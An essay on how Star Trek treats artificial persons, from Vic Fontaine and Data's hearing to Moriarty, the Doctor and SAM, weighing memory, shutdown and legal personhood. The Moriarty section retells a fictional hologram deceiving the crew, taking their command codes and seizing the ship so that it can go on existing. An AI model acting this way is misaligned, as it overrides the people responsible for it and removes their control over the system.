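"Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang", which aired eight weeks later, in February 1999, tests Vic's new life. Vic is singing for Bashir and O'Brien when the lounge turns into a sleazy dive full of showgirls. A gangster named Frankie Eyes announces that he has bought the hotel and that Vic is fired. O'Brien orders the computer to delete Frankie, then to freeze the program, and neither command works.

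Felix hid a "jack-in-the-box" in the software, a surprise plot twist to keep customers interested. The crew have to beat Frankie by methods that would have worked in 1962. They can't kill Frankie, because the mob would take revenge on Vic, and if Vic dies in the program, his matrix is gone for good. Frankie's men beat Vic up in his own suite anyway.

O'Brien could shut everything down and reset it. That would get rid of Frankie and put a healthy Vic Fontaine back on stage with all his songs and slang, but he would have no memory of Nog or anyone else he has met. *Voyager*'s Doctor has a smaller memory loss in an episode recapped in *Latent Image* (2021), where he finds evidence of an operation he performed but can't remember. Jammer's Reviews notes that nobody wants the reset, including Vic. So they decide to rob the casino. Frankie owes a share of the takings to a crime boss, Mr. Zeemo,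 who is coming to collect it, and if the safe is empty, Zeemo will deal with Frankie himself.

The robbery is more dangerous to Vic than the reset would have been. Zeemo arrives a day early, while Nog is still struggling to open the safe. Vic stalls him by pretending to know his girlfriend, and Frankie orders a henchman to kill Vic. Sisko saves him by throwing handfuls of cash into the air. The crew have risked losing Vic forever to save his memories, which is sensible only if they think that a Vic who had forgotten them would be a different man, or close to it. They also let him take part in the decision, as Nog had not done with his gift. Odo and Kira start investigating Frankie before Vic has agreed to anything, but he joins the planning, voices his doubts and then asks to be included. He could have left instead, since Bashir and O'Brien had just offered to move him into their Alamo program,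 but when Bashir suggests a vacation, Vic says "This is my life, remember?" and refuses.

Their regard for him has limits. Worf can't see why anyone is worried, because to him Vic doesn't exist. Sisko at first finds the fuss a little silly, though his real objection is that the program leaves out the racism that would have kept a Black man like him out of such a club in 1962. Sisko's girlfriend, Kasidy Yates, tells him he's supposed to help his friends and that Vic, hologram or not, is in trouble. Nog says he owes Vic for showing him that his career wasn't over, and Kira is grateful for Vic's help with Odo.

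These are all reasons to help a friend, and they wouldn't apply to a hologram nobody knew. O'Brien tries to delete Frankie without hesitation, and at the end everyone watches happily as Zeemo's men march Frankie away, presumably to be killed. Frankie shows no sign of knowing he's a hologram, which may be relevant, though nobody brings it up.

Felix also gets off lightly. His surprise is an exciting evening for a paying customer, but Hemenover's synopsis makes plain that for Vic it means eviction, a beating and possibly death. Vic can't believe that Felix would do this to him. Nog's bargain with Quark didn't protect Vic, because it secured the holosuite and the danger was in the program. When it's over, Kira asks Bashir to tell Felix that they have shut the lid on his jack-in-the-box, but no one asks Felix whether he has hidden anything else in the program.

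## How does Star Trek treat its other artificial persons?

Nobody on Deep Space Nine asks a court to decide what Vic is. *The Next Generation* had staged such a hearing for an android almost ten years earlier, and *Voyager* later staged one for a hologram. Both judges avoided saying whether the character was a person. Most of *Star Trek*'s other artificial characters never get a hearing, and what happens to them depends on whoever controls the machine.

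### Data's hearing

Data is an android and the second officer of the starship *Enterprise*. In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), the scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take him apart to learn how to build more androids like him. Data tries to resign, but Maddox argues that he is Starfleet's property and can't. Captain Phillipa Louvois, who hears the case, has no staff, so she makes Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, defend him and Data's friend William Riker argue against him.

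Riker does his duty thoroughly. Reactor recounts that he has Data bend a steel bar, removes Data's forearm and finally switches him off. Picard answers by going through the bag Data packed when he thought he was leaving. It holds keepsakes, including a portrait of Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate with whom Data had been intimate.

On the stand, Maddox defines sentience as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. He grants that Data is intelligent, and Picard shows that Data is self-aware by getting him to say where he is and what he stands to lose. The Companion credits Picard with proving consciousness too, but Reactor counts only the first two as established, which is closer to the scene. Picard only asks what Data would be if he were conscious in even the smallest degree, then turns to what Starfleet would do with thousands of Datas. His friend Guinan led him to that argument by reminding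 him that many worlds have kept "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work.

Louvois, who had earlier called Data a toaster, rules that he is not Starfleet's property and, as quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, "has the freedom to choose." She admits that she doesn't know whether he has a soul. The ruling settles little. In the next season, an admiral orders Data to hand over Lal, the daughter he has built. Picard countermands the order and protests that Starfleet acknowledges androids' sentience while ignoring their liberties. Lal suffers a fatal breakdown before anyone settles the dispute.

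Vic would do about as well as Data before Louvois. He is clever enough to manage what Odo and Kira each believe, and he knows what he is giving up when he shuts down his program. He even has something like Data's keepsakes, since he picks up the cane Nog leaves behind.

Vic's consciousness is as hard to prove as Data's. The Conversation's *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off?* distinguishes access consciousness, the ability to use information to guide action, from phenomenal consciousness, in which having the information also feels like something. Some people can pick up a pen that they can't consciously see, so they have access consciousness of the pen without phenomenal consciousness of it. Vic plainly has access consciousness, but phenomenal consciousness is harder to establish because neither he nor Data is built like us. Grech, Scerri and Zammit note in *Evil Doctor, Ethical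 Android* that the philosopher Ned Block used Data to illustrate this problem.

But Louvois's ruling would help Vic less. Data has his own body and can walk out of the courtroom, so he only needs Maddox to leave him alone, whereas Vic needs somebody to supply a holosuite. Vic does have the advantage of operating his own off switch, while Riker can reach Data's.

### Moriarty and the village

The *Enterprise* crew create a self-aware hologram by accident in "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988). Geordi La Forge is playing a Sherlock Holmes game with Data on the holodeck, and asks the computer for an opponent who can defeat Data, when he should have said Holmes. The computer therefore gives Professor Moriarty a mind of his own. Moriarty kidnaps the ship's doctor and gains some control over the ship, but gives up and asks only to go on existing. Picard stores Moriarty's program, hoping that someone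 will find a way for him to leave the holodeck.

Four years later, in "Ship in a Bottle", Barclay opens the file and finds that Moriarty has felt the time passing. Picard apologizes and says that the Federation's finest minds have worked on the problem. Moriarty, who has heard from none of them, doesn't believe him. Moriarty's experience gives Vic's friends a good reason to ask what being switched off is like.

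Moriarty traps Picard, Data and Barclay in a simulated *Enterprise*, tricks Picard into revealing his command codes and seizes the real ship. He wants to leave the holodeck with Countess Regina Bartholomew, a character created to be the love of his life. Picard tricks him in return by letting the couple believe they have reached the real world and are flying away in a shuttle. In fact, they are living in a small module that Barclay has attached to enough memory to last them a lifetime.

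The first episode nearly ended with a lie too. According to Reactor, the writers reportedly had Picard tell Moriarty that he couldn't leave the holodeck when he could, but *Star Trek*'s creator, Gene Roddenberry, rejected this because it made Picard look cruel. Roddenberry died in 1991, and the sequel ends with the opposite lie, that Moriarty has left when he hasn't. Picard has a much better excuse the second time, because Moriarty has threatened to destroy the ship with everyone aboard. Troi also has a point when she remarks, in Reactor's recap, that Picard gave Moriarty what he wanted, since Moriarty has his countess and a galaxy to explore.

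Moriarty had asked for the real galaxy, but he was given a simulated one and can't object because he doesn't know it's simulated. Vic's world is only a hotel and its surroundings, but he knows it's a simulation. He has also had a chance to compare it with another program, and he declined to move there.

*Deep Space Nine* handled a simulated world more honestly in "Shadowplay" (1994). Odo and Jadzia Dax visit a village where twenty-two people have vanished. They discover that the whole place is a hologram and its projector is failing. Dax can repair it only by shutting it down. The villagers learn what they are and, though frightened, agree to let her try. When she turns off the projector, only an old man named Rurigan remains in the empty valley. He is a refugee from a world the Dominion conquered, and he built the village as a copy of his home.

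Rurigan is ready to leave the holographic village switched off. Odo, who has seen him comforting his granddaughter, Taya, asks why it should matter to him if a hologram cries. "Because... I love her," Rurigan answers, in TrekCore's record of the scene. Dax brings everyone back, including the missing. At Rurigan's request, nobody tells the villagers that he is different from them.

Odo's argument works better as an appeal to Rurigan than as a general test of whether a life is real. Rurigan has spent years behaving as if Taya's tears matter, so he can hardly claim now that they don't. DeCandido, in his Reactor column, takes Odo's lesson to be that a life is real if somebody loves it and wants it to be safe. That can't be right in general, because Rurigan is dying and Taya won't become less real when he is gone.

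### The Doctor's memories and his manuscript

*Voyager*'s Doctor was meant to run for a few hours in an emergency, but he runs for years after the ship's medical staff are killed. Vermeesch gives much of the credit for his growth to Kes, the first crew member who consistently treats his thoughts and feelings as genuine. He also gets a difficult job and colleagues to quarrel with. Unlike Vic, he eventually gets a mobile emitter, a device on his arm that lets him walk anywhere.

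"Latent Image" aired about three weeks after "It's Only a Paper Moon". In the operation that the Doctor can't remember, he had time to save only one of two crew members, Harry Kim and Ahni Jetal, who had the same injury and the same chance of survival. He chose Kim, his friend. Jetal died, and the Doctor kept going over the decision until he could no longer work. Captain Kathryn Janeway had the memories erased and hid this from him for eighteen months.

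When he finds out, Janeway intends to erase his memories again, and compares him to a faulty replicator, the machine that makes the crew's meals. Seven of Nine, a crew member who is partly machine, asks whether Janeway would treat her the same way, and Janeway changes her mind. She restores his memories and has someone sit with him day and night, but two weeks later he is still struggling.

The m0vie blog (2017) interprets the episode to mean that memory holds an identity together. Vic's friends seem to agree when they refuse to reset him, and Vic himself wants to keep his memories. Janeway's choice is harder because the Doctor's memories are making him ill, and he is the only doctor aboard.

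During his breakdown, the Doctor begs the crew to reprogram him. Grech and colleagues see this as a sign that he wants a say in his own future, but it looks more like guilt. A human surgeon in that state would get company and treatment, which is what Janeway provides. Vermeesch concludes that the Doctor gains a right to an unaltered identity and continuous consciousness. "Right" is too strong a word, because his only protection is the captain's decision, which she could reverse.

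*Voyager* finally addresses the Doctor's legal rights in "Author, Author" (2001). He has written a holonovel, a story that people play through on a holodeck, about a hologram whose crew abuse him. His publisher, Ardon Broht, releases a draft without permission and says that holograms have no rights. Broht likens the Doctor to a replicator. Tuvok, arguing the Doctor's case, replies that he has never met a replicator that could compose music or perform microsurgery. Others testify to the Doctor's friendships, ambition and mistakes.

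The arbitrator won't declare the Doctor a person. But according to TrekCore's *Author, Author Synopsis*, which comes from the official *Star Trek* site, he extends the legal definition of an artist to include the Doctor and orders Broht to recall the work. The final scene shows an asteroid where hundreds of holograms identical to the Doctor work as miners.

/Film's *What Are Photonics?* therefore wrongly claims that this episode settled the issue of hologram rights and that the Doctor won autonomy for the laborers, when he won only control of a manuscript. In an essay for the official site, Lauren Busser (2020) more accurately calls the ruling a first step. Anthony Oliveira (2019), in *A Trick of the Light*, notes that holograms are still a laboring class without rights when *Voyager* ends.

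The ruling itself is also odd. Reactor says the law defines an artist as a person who creates an original work, so the arbitrator has to bend the definition to avoid deciding whether the Doctor is a person. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* considers this a serious problem with the ending. DeCandido is annoyed that no one mentions Data's hearing, which he says established Data's sentience. Louvois didn't go that far, but Tuvok could still have used her ruling to show that a manufactured being need not be property.

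Vic might qualify as an artist under the new definition because he can produce fifteen arrangements of "I'll Be Seeing You". If so, he could stop Quark from selling recordings of them without his consent, but not from closing the holosuite.

### Michael Sullivan's snoring

A year after deciding that the Doctor has a self she mustn't tamper with, Janeway freely alters another hologram. In "Fair Haven" (2000), the crew relax in a simulated Irish village that runs around the clock during a long storm. Janeway likes Michael Sullivan, who keeps the pub, so she edits his program to make him better educated and more outspoken. She also deletes his wife and adjusts his height and facial hair.

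The romance goes well until Sullivan snores. Janeway is about to correct the snoring when it strikes her that he is an illusion, and she leaves him without a word. Sullivan drinks, starts a fight and climbs a tree, shouting her name. The Doctor advises her to stop controlling him and let him snore. She orders the computer to block her from changing his personality, but she doesn't bring back his wife.

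Sullivan's village runs day and night, as Vic's lounge does after Nog's gift, so running continuously can't be enough to make a hologram free. In a later episode, "Spirit Folk", heavy use damages the software that keeps the villagers from noticing anything strange. They see the crew doing impossible things and conclude that the crew are spirits. Janeway tells Sullivan that she and her crew are time travelers, so he doesn't learn that he is a hologram. Vermeesch points out that he still has no real control over his existence.

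Sullivan's case also shows that affection can be a poor guide to whether someone is a person. Janeway likes him partly because she has rewritten him to suit her, so her affection is little evidence of what he was before. When Vic made the singer Lola to adore Odo, Odo at least saw this problem. Nobody rewrites Vic to make him better company, and his friends put up with his meddling.

### SAM's childhood

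*Starfleet Academy*, which began in 2026, takes place eight centuries after *Voyager*. Holographic beings are now called photonics, and according to Vermeesch, the Federation recognizes them as sentient and gives them the same rights as organic beings. But the photonics of the planet Kasq withdrew from the galaxy because they feared enslavement, and they created a cadet named SAM to find out whether it was safe to make contact.

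SAM looks seventeen but is only a few months old. After a mission on which a friend dies, her program begins to fail, and repairs don't last. Reactor's *Theatre Kids* (2026), a review of "The Life of the Stars", explains the diagnosis: people learn to bear suffering while growing up, and SAM never grew up. So the photonics of Kasq remake her as a baby, and the Doctor, who is still running after eight hundred years, raises her. She keeps her earlier memories. Time moves faster on Kasq, and her seventeen-year childhood takes two weeks elsewhere, according to CinemaBlend's *How Star Trek*. Inverse's *Trek Family* stresses that she and the Doctor live through those years rather than receiving them as a simulation.

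Raising SAM is also a treatment for the Doctor, who had refused even to hold SAM's hand. Long ago, on *Voyager*, he created a holographic family and watched his daughter Belle die, and he has since outlived nearly everyone he loved. He avoided SAM because he didn't want to lose anyone else, much as Nog hid from what frightened him. Looking after Nog changed Vic too, but here the patient and the carer are both holograms.

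Bennett, commenting on that review, objected that Belle was never sentient, only a program imitating a child. Another reader replied that the Doctor's attachment was real anyway. They can both be right, because his grief is evidence of what he felt, not of what Belle felt. This is another reason not to use love as the test of who is real.

Nog couldn't have a second childhood to remedy his trauma. The diagnosis also doesn't fit every hologram. Vic never had a childhood, yet he gets over an eviction and a beating with no sign of lasting harm, although nobody examines him. SAM loses less by being remade than Vic would have lost in a reset, but an upbringing may change her character, and remaking someone is still drastic.

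The cadets back at the Academy are a closer parallel to Nog. A visiting teacher, Sylvia Tilly, has them work on Thornton Wilder's play *Our Town* to help them deal with the same mission. One cadet, Tarima, resists for a long time, but Tilly persists. Like Vic's lounge, the play is a make-believe place where an injured person can spend some time. But Tarima's classmates, including her brother, are in the play with her, while Nog's family only visited.

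### Does Vic just have the right friends?

Redshirts Always Die's *The Moral Case Against The Holodeck* argues that the crews treat Vic and the Doctor as living beings only because they have come to like them. It contrasts Picard's defense of Data with the way he talks to Moriarty. The crew's indifference to Frankie Eyes is one of many examples that support this argument. In another, Janeway deletes Sullivan's wife after learning to respect the Doctor.

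But liking doesn't explain everything. The Doctor was rude and unpopular when Kes began to take his feelings seriously. Odo and Dax had only just met the villagers when they offered to help, though Odo soon grew fond of Taya. Janeway was already fond of the Doctor when she erased his memories, and Seven changed her mind with an argument about consistency. Friendship gives Kira and Odo better evidence about Vic, as well as a reason to favor him. They have seen him make plans and defy instructions, which a stranger who stayed for one song would not have seen. But they can't justify assuming that there is nothing to discover about holograms they don't know.

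A court can protect someone the judge doesn't like or understand. Although Louvois thinks of Data as an appliance and is unsure whether he has a soul, she stops Maddox. But Data needed Picard to argue for him, and the Doctor needed Tuvok. The holograms in the mine have no captain to request a hearing, and they remain there after the Doctor wins his case.

Vic's friends can also give him help that a court might never order, as when they rob a casino for him. A ruling that he was free to choose would forbid anyone to dismantle him, but it wouldn't require Quark to provide a holosuite.

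Vic depends on his friends to keep his program running, and they can leave. Redshirts Always Die asks whether Quark or Kira would simply turn him off after Sisko disappears in the final episode. It wrongly credits Sisko with the order to keep the program running, which Nog arranged, but the worry is sound. O'Brien, Worf and Odo also leave the station in that episode. Nog remains, but he is an officer whom Starfleet can transfer. If he goes and Quark wants his holosuite back, Vic will need a right to keep running that he can claim against Quark, who doesn't care for him.
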